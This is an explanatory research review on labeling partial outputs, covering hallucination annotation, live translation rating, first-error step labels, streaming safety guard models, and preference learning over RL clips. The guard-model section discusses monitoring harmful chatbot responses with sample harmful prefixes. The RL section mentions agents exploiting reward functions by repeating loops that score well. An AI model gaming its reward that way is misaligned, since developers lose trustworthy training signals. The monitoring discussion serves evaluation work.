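In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues asked three small language models 300 questions and had people check the 900 answers for false statements. The models could write at most 96 or 128 tokens, and this limit cut off 258 answers. One annotator labeled all 900 answers as written. A second independently labeled 300 of them, including 87 of the cut-off ones.

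The annotators marked an answer as a *hallucination* if it contradicted the reference answer or made any specific false claim, such as a wrong name or date. They could look up a claim online if the reference didn't settle it. They did not mark an answer down for being vague or incomplete.

The table shows agreement with the first annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPT-5-mini was one of seven models tested as automated judges.

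| Compared with the first annotator | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 [0.73, 0.91] | 0.75 [0.61, 0.86] |
| GPT-5-mini, looking for false claims | 0.80 [0.74, 0.85] | 0.53 [0.41, 0.64] |
| GPT-5-mini, looking for claims the reference doesn't support | 0.51 [0.45, 0.57] | 0.25 [0.17, 0.33] |

The two people agreed nearly as well about the cut-off answers as about the complete ones. The gap in agreement, 0.09 before rounding, amounts to three or four extra disagreements among the 87 cut-off answers. The overlap between the intervals doesn't by itself show that agreement held steady. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, the gap has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the data fit anything from a slight rise in agreement to a drop of 0.24.

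GPT-5-mini's agreement fell by 0.27 when it looked for false claims, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. Its drop was 0.18 larger than the human raters' drop, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.20, so it is not clear that people handle unfinished text better than the model does.

The instructions affected agreement about as much as the missing text did. With instructions to count every claim that the reference didn't support, including true ones, GPT-5-mini's agreement on *complete* answers was 0.51, about the same as its agreement on cut-off answers under the better prompt.

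### Cut off, long or just hard?

Most of the cut-off answers, 192 of 258, came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Nearly two-thirds of the TruthfulQA answers hit the length limit, compared with 11% of the answers from the other two question sets. The two annotators' kappa on TruthfulQA was 0.69, even lower than their kappa on cut-off answers. They may have agreed less about cut-off answers because most came from a question set that is hard to judge, or they may have agreed less about TruthfulQA because so many of its answers were incomplete. Readers can't tell which, because the study reports agreement by question set and by completeness, but not by both at once.

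Cut-off answers are also long, and Valjakka and colleagues think that length explains the drop. Their three best automated judges disagreed with the first annotator on only 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. The rate rose steadily with length, and long complete answers caused nearly as much disagreement as cut-off ones. (The comparison is not quite like with like. One model's limit was 96 tokens, so complete answers longer than that came from the other two.)

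Length would have this effect because a single false claim makes an answer a hallucination. If two raters disagree on 2% of claims in answers that are otherwise true, they will disagree on 4% of answers with two claims and 18% of answers with ten. However, the breakdown by length covers only the automated judges, so it doesn't show that length also explains the drop in agreement between the two people.

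If length is the cause, prefix labels may be more reliable than the table suggests. The finished version of a cut-off answer would have been even longer, with more claims to disagree about, so people might agree more about a prefix than about its completion. The table can't show this because it compares cut-off answers with different answers, most of them shorter.

The much lower kappa on cut-off responses in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* may be partly due to its different task. Its annotators judged whether a response was correct, and a cut-off response may end before it gives an answer.

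### A false date stays false

Factual errors are probably easier to judge in a prefix than preference is, because later text seldom removes them. Valjakka and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says that the city dates from 1887. That answer is a hallucination however it continues. With 1 for a hallucination and 0 for none, the labels should nearly always satisfy

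$$y(\text{completion}) \ge y(\text{prefix}).$$

A label of 1 is therefore unlikely to change as the answer continues, but a label of 0 may change. Suppose a prefix contains no errors and five more claims are on the way, each with a 5% chance of being false. The completed answer will contain an error 23% of the time, and the correct label will then change from 0 to 1. Preference ratings can change in either direction.

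The rule fails when later words change what earlier ones assert, as when an answer describes a popular belief before explaining why it is wrong. A cut in the middle of a date or name can also leave a claim that nobody can check.

The annotators' agreement is also weak evidence of how good the answers were. Under their rules, they counted "I am not sure" as free of hallucination, along with an answer that stops before it has said anything useful. They were instructed to judge only the text so far, so the missing part was irrelevant. The missing part is harder to ignore when raters must choose the better of two unfinished answers.

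### Four buttons under a video

Simultaneous speech translation systems translate a talk as the speaker talks. Viewers read each sentence as it grows, so rating the subtitles during the talk produces many judgments of unfinished text. *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022) is an early study of this method, called *continuous rating*. The researchers recruited 32 native Czech speakers to watch or listen to German recordings with live Czech subtitles. The recordings totaled almost two hours and included European Parliament speeches and educational videos for children.

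Viewers had four buttons, from 0 ("I do not understand at all") to 3 ("Good"). The researchers suggested pressing one every 5 to 10 seconds, or whenever their opinion changed. Afterward, viewers answered factual questions about the recording in their own words. A teacher of German had written roughly one question for every 30 seconds, based on the original speech, not the translation. Viewers also said whether they had learned each answer from the subtitles, the sound or the picture, or already knew it.

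The system often rewrote its subtitles as the speaker got further into a sentence. A language model normally only adds words, so people who rate its prefixes don't have this problem. The rewriting mattered little for comprehension. Viewers answered 33% of the questions correctly with ordinary live subtitles in the preferred layout and 36% when the subtitles showed their final wording from the start, a difference that could be chance. People who could browse the finished translation while answering got 59%. Reading the text only once and having to remember it seems to have lowered scores far more than the provisional wording did. Raters can reread half a chatbot answer, so they should understand more of it than these viewers understood of the subtitles.

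### Ratings from people who could follow the German

To find out whether the ratings reflected understanding, Javorský and colleagues located the moment in each speech that contained the answer to a question. They then tested whether the button each viewer pressed most often around that moment was related to the viewer's answer.

Of the 32 viewers, eight said they knew no German, ten said they were beginners and 14 said they were more advanced. Ratings were clearly related to correct answers among beginners and advanced viewers (p < 0.0001 in each group), but not among viewers with no German (p ≈ 0.25). Only the advanced viewers' ratings were clearly related to wrong answers. A mistranslation can read well, so a viewer who can't follow the speech has no reason to rate it lower.

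The researchers conclude that people who know the source language judge whether the translation is accurate, while the others judge only how readable and steady it is. They recommend raters whose German is at least upper-intermediate and preferably advanced. The conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully support it for the viewers without German. There were only eight of them, and there was some sign that their ratings were related to leaving questions unanswered.

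The subtitles also lagged behind the speech, while the researchers matched ratings to the timing of the speech. Viewers who relied on subtitles may therefore have been rating the previous sentence. This could hide a real link, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the beginners also relied on subtitles and their ratings did show a link.

A link between ratings and correct answers across a whole group doesn't show that ratings followed each person's understanding from moment to moment. The link could arise because some videos are easier than others, or because attentive viewers give higher ratings and also remember more. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need to compare good and bad moments for the same person in the same video.

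The advanced viewers are also an odd test of the subtitles because viewers at intermediate level and above got many of their correct answers from the sound. They were comparing the translation with speech they could largely understand. The speech often ran ahead of the translation, so they knew something about how an unfinished sentence should end, which someone reading half a model response doesn't.

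*Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), the researchers' pilot, had similar results. Ratings were related to correct answers among the four people who knew some German, but not clearly among the ten who knew little or none. The larger study appears to include these 14 people, so it doesn't independently confirm the pilot's results.

### From single clicks to a ranking of systems

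The organizers of the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), an annual speech translation competition, adopted the method. For the 2022 event, they planned to collect continuous ratings from native German speakers fluent in English as they listened to the English speech and watched live German captions. They also planned to include captions of human interpreters' translations as a benchmark. In *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Macháček, Bojar and Dabre later found that standard automatic measures of translation quality correlated well with these ratings.

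*Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of human ratings for five English-to-German systems. One group rated the translations continuously as they appeared, while professional translators scored segments of the finished text from 0 to 100. Averaged by system, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, so both groups put the systems in much the same order.

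With five systems, though, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Averages can also agree closely even when single ratings are poor. Suppose system A is 0.2 points better than system B on the four-button scale, and each click has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. One click for each system would put A ahead only 56% of the time. Averaging 400 clicks for each system would put A ahead more than 99% of the time, provided that the errors were independent. Continuous rating could therefore be reliable for comparing systems but not for judging a single subtitle. A reward model that has to choose between two prefixes needs reliable judgments of single outputs.

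Finished segments also sometimes began or ended mid-sentence, because the researchers divided every translation at the same points to compare systems. In one example, the main verb of a German sentence ended up in the previous segment. A translator who saw only the second part would find the verb missing and mark the translation down. As a precaution, Sperber and colleagues showed translators the segments before and after the one they were scoring, but did not measure how large the penalty would have been without them.

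Raters might also mark a prefix down because it stops in an awkward place, but if they saw the next part, they would no longer be judging the prefix alone. The researchers could instead cut the text only at the ends of sentences. They could also tell raters not to penalize an abrupt ending, much as the hallucination annotators had instructions not to penalize incomplete answers.

Later evaluations of simultaneous translation have often returned to rating finished translations. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024) describes direct scoring of translations and, for Japanese, a professional interpreter who marked errors while reading the translation beside a transcript of the speech. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2024), 18 people rated transcripts on six-point scales, first for how understandable they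 were and then for accuracy. For *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026), five people from the authors' laboratory, including some of the authors, scored recordings of single translated sentences. These methods measure the quality of a finished translation but not the judgments people make while it is still appearing.

### Agreement in one case, understanding in the other

The hallucination study measures reliability. Despite the word "reliable" in their title, Javorský and colleagues test something closer to validity, namely whether viewers' ratings correspond to their understanding. They don't report how much different viewers agreed about the same moment.

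In both cases, the encouraging results come from raters who had something to check the text against. The annotators had a reference answer and the web, and the viewers who knew German had the original speech. The viewers who knew no German were more like a rater reading half of an answer about an unfamiliar subject, who can tell whether the text is clear but may not notice that it is wrong.

Neither study had people judge the same passage again once it was complete. In the subtitle study, viewers did also rate the whole translation at the end of each recording, but the study compares these final ratings with the live ones only as averages for different subtitle layouts. Subtitles placed over the picture got a higher average final rating than subtitles below it (2.59 compared with 2.00 out of 5), but a slightly lower average live rating (1.42 compared with 1.47 out of 3). These differences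 could easily be due to chance.

Both groups of researchers have published their data, so parts of the missing comparison would take little work. Researchers could check whether each viewer's live ratings predict their final rating. The hallucination dataset marks the answers that hit the length limit, and the models that wrote them are openly available, so researchers could also have the models finish all 258 answers and ask the same annotators to label them again.

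## Marking the first wrong step or the first unsafe sentence

Annotators can mark where a text goes wrong instead of rating it. In a mathematical solution they look for the first wrong step, and in a chatbot response they may look for the first unsafe sentence. Each mark implies a judgment of several prefixes, because an annotator who marks step 5 accepts the solution up to step 4 and rejects it from step 5 on. But these judgments are prefix labels only if the annotator made each one before seeing the later steps. An annotator who has already read the whole solution judges step 4 knowing what comes after it.

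### What the annotators could see

For *ToolComp* (2025), a dataset of problems that a model solves with software tools, annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect before the model wrote the next one, so these are true prefix labels. They also rewrote every step they rejected, and the model continued from the new version. This produces a good solution, but it doesn't show whether the model would have recovered from its original mistake.

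The best-known step labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labelers marked each step of a math solution *positive* if it was correct and reasonable, *negative* if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and *neutral* if it was ambiguous, such as a technically valid step that was a poor idea. In the first phase, they labeled each solution as it was being written. In the second, the model had already written the whole solution, and labelers stopped at the first negative step. In both phases, they knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. Someone who knows the answer can often tell whether a partial solution is leading to it, so even the first-phase labelers had more information than the prefix.

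Most later datasets use finished solutions. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, which slowed the labelling and made the labels worse, so the researchers gave them reference solutions and answers. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) also had the standard solution. The *ProcessBench* experts hesitated even though they could see the whole solution they were judging, so a rater with half a solution and no reference would probably find the task harder.

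The datasets also define a bad step differently. *Let's Verify Step by Step* labels a step by whether the step itself is sound, which is a judgment of current quality. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three categories but labels a step positive or neutral as long as the solution can still reach the correct answer, and negative once it leaves the path to that answer. This is closer to a judgment of potential. Taken literally, this definition would rule out almost every negative label, because a later line can nearly always correct an earlier one. *AutoPRM* avoids the problem by counting a step as a significant error if it is incorrect or if the solution can't succeed "without revising that step."

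### How well people agree on the first error

Raters can agree almost perfectly on the first wrong step. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), at least three people checked each of 1,200 model solutions to four kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. They read the steps in order and stopped at the first mistake. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998. The researchers had chosen puzzles whose mistakes are unambiguous and can be spotted without expertise, so this is agreement under the best conditions. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, also includes a fifth task that they labeled mostly by computer.

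Even here, high agreement did not guarantee correct labels. Of the 300 arithmetic solutions, 255 ended in a wrong answer, but only 238 contained a mistake according to the annotators' majority labels. So at least 17 solutions reached a wrong answer even though the majority rejected none of their steps. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong only because of their format, since a computer checked them for an exact match. In any that were really wrong, most annotators overlooked a mistake.

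People agree less about science and logic. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark the first wrong step in each solution and explain the error. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or argue against them. In a second round, they read the replies and decided whether to change their labels. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because the three annotators still gave three different labels or because they found no error although the final answer was wrong.

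| | BIG-Bench Mistake (four puzzles) | *ProcessBench* | *LSR-Ben* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per solution | 3 or more | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Help beyond the solution | Guidelines | Reference solution and answer | The others' labels and reasons, after a disagreement |
| Discarded | None; the majority decides | About 30% | About 15% |
| Agreement on the rest | Alpha of 0.979–0.998 | First three people unanimous on 48–96%, depending on the problems | All three unanimous on 76% |

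The 76% for *LSR-Ben* appears to describe agreement after the discussions, so it overstates how often people agree independently. Agreement averages 81% across the nine subject areas, which are almost equal in size, so one of the published figures may be wrong. Including the discarded solutions, all three people eventually agreed on roughly two-thirds of the solutions.

In *ProcessBench*, agreement depended on how hard the problem was and whether the answer was right. The first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the hardest Olympiad problems. Experts can disagree in more ways about a faulty solution, because the error could be in any of eight or nine steps. The 47.8% excludes solutions on which no three of five experts could agree. If the researchers discarded 30% of the hardest problems too,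 the first three experts agreed on only about a third of the original faulty solutions.

Discarding disputed cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs dependable answers, but it makes the published labels poor evidence of how reliably one person can judge an arbitrary prefix.

### Wrong steps that still lead to right answers

In one of Tyen and colleagues' examples, the model has to sort "hypochlorite," "ponderosa," "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but lists all four words in the correct order in the fifth. The annotators were right to mark the fourth step, but anyone who predicted a correct answer would also have been right.

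Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest set. A later step may have repaired the error, as in the word-sorting example. But a second error may also have canceled the first, or the wrong step may not have affected the answer.

Labelers who stop at the first error don't have to judge the steps after it. If a solution has $x = 2$ where it should have $x = 3$, the later algebra may be flawless and still give the wrong result, and it is unclear whether to call those steps correct. Some datasets treat every step after the first error as wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that this no longer suits models that check their own work. They propose labeling a later step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (*error propagation*)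 and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts again with a sound approach (*error cessation*).

A person could apply both rules to an unfinished output because they depend only on the text so far. Under either rule, a later correction doesn't change the label of the original mistake, because the earlier step is still wrong.

### Correct, or likely to succeed?

Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers often sample continuations from each step instead and count how many reach the correct answer. This success rate estimates expected quality rather than recording whether the step is right, as a correctness label does.

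Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24, which is 408, and reaches the answer by an indirect route. The last column gives invented figures for how many of ten continuations reach 408 when the model resumes from the end of that step. When the model starts from scratch, nine out of ten succeed.

| Step | Label under Yang and colleagues' rules | Label if everything after the first error is wrong | Continuations that reach 408 |
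|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 17 × 20 = 340 | Correct | Correct | 9 |
| 2. 17 × 4 = 58 | Wrong | Wrong | 7 |
| 3. 340 + 58 = 398 | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| 4. Check: 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | Correct | Wrong | 10 |
| 5. 340 + 68 = 408 | Correct | Wrong | 10 |

Step 2 is false, but the model usually corrects the error and succeeds 70% of the time. Turning such a rate into a label requires a cutoff. A common rule accepts a step if at least one continuation succeeds, and here it would accept all five steps. This rule comes close to measuring potential, and it becomes more lenient with more samples. If the model repairs a mistake 10% of the time, the rule will accept that mistake in 57% of cases with eight continuations and in 97% with 32.

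*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate after a step by the rate before any step, and rejects the step if the result is 0.5 or less. (The method also weights continuations by their probability under the model, which the example leaves out.) Step 2 passes with 7/9, or 0.78, but step 3 fails with 4/9, or 0.44, so this method would place the first error at step 3, while a person would place it at step 2.

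The two kinds of label can also differ because the method rejects a correct step. Suppose another solution begins by rewriting 17 × 24 as 20.5² − 3.5². This is correct, since 17 is 20.5 − 3.5 and 24 is 20.5 + 3.5, but a weak model may well get the squares wrong. If only three continuations in ten succeed, the ratio is 0.33, and the method rejects the step.

Both estimates depend on which model finishes the solution, but a person's correctness label doesn't. If a stronger model always caught the mistake in step 2 and always squared 20.5 correctly, both prefixes would have a success rate of 100%, and the estimate would no longer distinguish the false one from the true one. When Yang and colleagues had two models finish the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting labels matched for only 79% of the steps, and for a smaller share in longer solutions.

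Direct comparisons confirm that human labels can differ from labels based on sampled continuations, but they don't establish how often. Sun, Du and colleagues examined 1,000 steps that people had labeled for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and found that some of the steps marked wrong still led to correct answers. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which labels steps from sampled continuations, the researchers inspected 450 labels and changed 46, about 10%. They were correcting existing labels, and people who labeled the steps from scratch might disagree more often. The difference between the two kinds of label may also help explain why half of the tested steps that a person marked in Shen and colleagues' failed coding runs had not lowered the agent's chance of success.

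### Where a response becomes unsafe

Companies use *guard models* to check what a chatbot writes, and some can interrupt a response while it is still appearing. To test whether they react in time, researchers need to know where the harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, had annotators mark the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or "controversial," meaning that its harmfulness depends on context or policy. It used sentences rather than tokens because annotators agree too little about individual tokens. The researchers removed cases with inconsistent marks, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included the model's reasoning. Annotators worked from finished responses, so these are not prefix labels either.

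Even when annotators agree on which sentence is the first unsafe one, the exact word to mark can remain undefined. Suppose a response says "Tell her you're calling from the bank and ask for the code." An annotator could mark "Tell," where the instruction begins, "bank," where the deception appears, or "code," where the purpose becomes clear. Somebody who has read only as far as "bank" might think that the advice is for a bank employee. An annotator who has read to the end knows that it describes a scam, and may mark "Tell" for that reason. Annotators who know the ending can therefore mark a point where nobody who had read only that far could have objected.

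Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that the marked sentences in Qwen3Guard's test set usually begin with neutral words. They therefore count a guard model as on time if it reacts by the end of the marked sentence. This rule is fair to models that wait for evidence, but it can't be used to detect models that react too soon, because a reaction to the first word of the response also counts as on time.

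They also found that the marked sentence was the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses. This makes it less impressive that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard first reacted within the marked sentence in 86% of the ordinary responses. A guard model that flagged the first sentence of every response would have scored 91%. Such a model would be useless in practice because it would also block every safe response, but this test contains only unsafe ones.

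### Guard models that react before the marked point

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark the tokens with explicitly risky content in 300 responses, and took the first marked token as the onset. They chose responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate, which probably made the marks more reliable than they would be for ordinary responses, where harm can build up over several sentences.

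Two guard models, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and one called SCM, tended to react before the point the annotators had marked. Fang and colleagues conclude that these models respond to suspicious keywords before anything unsafe has appeared. Their own method's reaction points had about the same overall distribution as the annotators' marks, but two distributions can match even when the individual points don't. For example, if the harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 60% of the way through another, a model that reacts at 60% in the first and 20% in the second matches the distribution but misplaces the harm in both responses.

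An early reaction could also be a good forecast. All 300 responses did become unsafe, so a model that flagged one early was right about how it would end. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard model to make such forecasts. For each prefix, they sample 16 continuations from four language models, have another model score the harmfulness of each completed response, and use the average score as the training target. Their example is a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must," which contains nothing explicit yet but would presumably become harmful in most continuations.

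Safe responses are a better test of the keyword explanation. In Kavumba and colleagues' experiments, the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, wrongly flagged 4.6% of a set of harmless responses that share many words with unsafe requests. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SentGuard* that the same model flagged between 4% and 15% of safe responses at some point, depending on the test set. These false alarms are too rare to suggest that the model reacts to keywords alone.

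Qwen3Guard's training labels combine a forecast with a judgment of the text so far. A token counts as the onset only if at least 85% of sampled continuations turn out unsafe or controversial and a language model that sees only the prefix also labels it unsafe. The researchers instructed this model not to predict what comes next. They added this check because a language model can write something harmful after a harmless beginning. They chose the 85% threshold because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

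### When the text so far is enough

Raters have a firm criterion for judging an unfinished output when the text so far is enough to settle the question. Nothing written later can make a false date correct or make 17 × 4 equal 58, and a complete set of instructions for a scam remains harmful even if a warning follows. Raters can disagree about such cases, but someone can check who is right without seeing the rest of the output.

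Other faults depend on text that doesn't exist yet. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error. Suppose a solution divides both sides of an equation by $x$ without mentioning that $x$ could be zero. An annotator with the finished solution can see whether it deals with that case later, but a rater with only the prefix must either guess or mark an omission that the next line may repair. Similarly, readers in the word-by-word experiments sometimes rejected a question that could still have made sense.

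Judging whether a step is useful also partly requires a forecast. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared step labels from different language models and found a kappa of 0.82 for steps that stated an answer, 0.52 for steps that searched for information and 0.12 for whether a thought added "new useful information." Thoughts made up only a tenth of the sample and no people took part, so this is weak evidence about human agreement. But people would face the same difficulty, because a thought's usefulness often depends on what the model does with it.

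Instructions can keep raters from labeling a step by what they expect to come next. In *StepSafe* (2026), language models label the safety of actions one step at a time. Both the model that proposes a label and the model that checks it see only the history so far. The checker looks for specific errors, such as objecting to a hypothetical harm or treating a proposed action as if it had already happened. Human annotators could follow the same rules. Yu and colleagues' dataset also has an "uncertain" label for prefixes, which would let a rater record a suspicion without calling the text unsafe.

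Under strict rules of this kind, "To build a bomb, first you must" would count as safe because it contains no instructions. That label is reasonable for the text so far, but a system relying on it would not stop there. Raters who are asked for a warning instead have to predict what comes next, so they need to know which model will finish the sentence. One model might list materials, while another might continue "understand that I can't help with this."

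## Comparing short clips of behavior in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *reward function* sets how much each action earns, and it is hard to write one that the agent can't exploit. Researchers can instead learn the reward function from people's choices between examples of the agent's behavior. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this approach in 2017 with simulated robots and games, asking people which of two short clips they preferred.

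Clips are much easier to compare than full recordings. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) give the example of autonomous driving, where a person would struggle to compare two drives that each last hours. They add that many short comparisons provide more information than a few long ones of the same total length.

A clip is an unfinished episode. It may stop just before the agent reaches its goal or crashes, so a person who prefers one clip could be judging what happened in it or what will probably happen next. Raters of half-written responses face the same ambiguity. Clips are easier to study because researchers can use a simple game, set the rewards themselves, calculate what each clip is worth under each interpretation, and check which calculation matches people's choices.

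### Three ways to score a clip

A clip is a series of situations and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there and $T$ is the number of actions. Each action earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Researchers have proposed three scores that might explain people's choices:

$$\text{partial return: } R = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

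$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big[R + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = R + V(s_T)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward an agent would collect from situation $s$ onward if it made the best possible decisions. $V(s)$ is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong.

*Partial return* counts only the reward inside the clip. *Regret* measures how much the agent has thrown away: the best total available at the start, minus the best total still available at the end. It is zero if every decision was the best one. *Bootstrapped return* adds the rater's forecast to the reward so far. In each case, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person chooses one of them. (For regret, the lower score is the better one.)

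This formula for regret applies when actions have predictable results. When results depend on chance, regret is based on the result each decision would produce on average, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip begins but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5.

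| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible future at the start, $V^*(s_0)$ | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible future at the end, $V^*(s_T)$ | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with an accurate forecast | −100 | −5 |

The car heading for the wall has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened to it yet. It does much worse on the other two scores, and most people would presumably agree that it is doing much worse.

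Regret and bootstrapped return can rank two clips differently when the clips start in different situations. If a car is already sliding and its driver limits the damage to 50, the best possible result, the regret is 0 and the bootstrapped return is −50. If another driver scrapes a wall for no reason, the regret is 5 and the bootstrapped return is −5. The first driver's lower regret reflects better decisions, even though the second driver had a better outcome.

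Two answers to the same prompt start from the same state, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels out. Regret then ranks them by the best ending each could still have, and bootstrapped return ranks them by the ending the rater expects. A rater of prefixes may therefore be judging current quality, potential or expected final quality, which correspond roughly to partial return, regret and bootstrapped return. When both answers are *finished*, nothing is still to come, so all three scores give the same ranking. Developers can therefore ignore the distinction if they compare only finished answers to single questions, but not if they collect labels on prefixes.

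### What 50 people chose

The study with the car example also tested whether partial return or regret better explains real choices. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk learned a game, with rewards described as dollars, in which a delivery van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Participants drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

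Regret predicted people's choices modestly better than partial return did. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Both scores left most of the choices unexplained, partly because people could answer "same," and no score can predict those answers better than a coin flip. The researchers had also designed the game so that bad driving was obvious but the best route was hard to find, which makes it difficult for anyone to choose exactly as regret predicts.

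A second analysis tested more directly whether people looked beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip where the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This result supports bootstrapped return as much as regret, since both include the value of the final position. The main comparison of losses did not include bootstrapped return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points to similar evidence in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work. The 2017 method assumed partial return, but the reward functions it learned also gave credit for rewards still to come.

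*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return have worked so well if people don't choose by it. Suppose people choose by regret, but the training method assumes partial return. The method then learns the *advantage* instead of the reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action, so an agent that treats it as reward will still choose the best action every time. In practice the learned function contains errors, which can do harm if they make some loop of actions score above zero, because the agent can then gain by repeating the loop.

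Knox and colleagues extend this analysis to chatbots. A reply in the middle of a conversation is one step of a longer episode, so a person rating even a finished reply may take into account where they expect the conversation to go. Developers usually treat the score as the reward for that reply alone and ignore what comes later.

### When the rater is wrong about the future

Regret compares the agent's decisions with the best possible ones, so a rater can judge by regret accurately only if they know the best decisions. Marklund and Van Roy ask what happens when the rater is mistaken. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and the rater may wrongly believe that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it reappears on the right.

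Suppose the robot is in the second of eight cells in a row and the treasure is in the eighth. Reaching the treasure adds 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return if the rater thinks the left edge is a dead end | −1 + (10 − 7) = 2 | −2 + (10 − 4) = 4 |
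| Bootstrapped return if the rater thinks the robot reappears on the right | −1 + (10 − 1) = 8 | −2 + (10 − 4) = 4 |

Both raters want the same thing but choose different clips. Partial return can't explain the choice of clip B, because clip A has the higher partial return whatever the rater believes.

Suppose that the left edge really is a dead end, and that a training method assumes raters choose by regret and know the grid. When a mistaken rater chooses clip A, the method can explain the choice only by inferring that the rater values something at the left edge, so it will train the robot to go there. A method based on bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to the rater overestimating $V$ at the left edge. It can then keep the reward on the treasure and train the robot to go right.

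Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general, given two assumptions. First, the rater's goals fit some reward function, meaning the rater prefers whichever of two complete futures has more total reward on average. Second, the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following it. The rater must imagine the future by the same rules after every clip, and the clip's effects must eventually fade. Under these assumptions, bootstrapped return can reproduce all the rater's choices, and in any combination of $r$ and $V$ that does so, $r$ correctly represents the rater's goals, even if $V$ is inaccurate.

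When two clips end in the same cell, the rater's forecast is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Choices between clips that end in different cells then reveal the forecasts.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both. However, even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times as many as the 50 people in the van experiment supplied. The researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs of clips that ended in the same cell, and learning was faster when all clips ended in the same cell. The test shows that the method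 works if people choose by bootstrapped return, but no people took part, so it doesn't show whether they choose that way.

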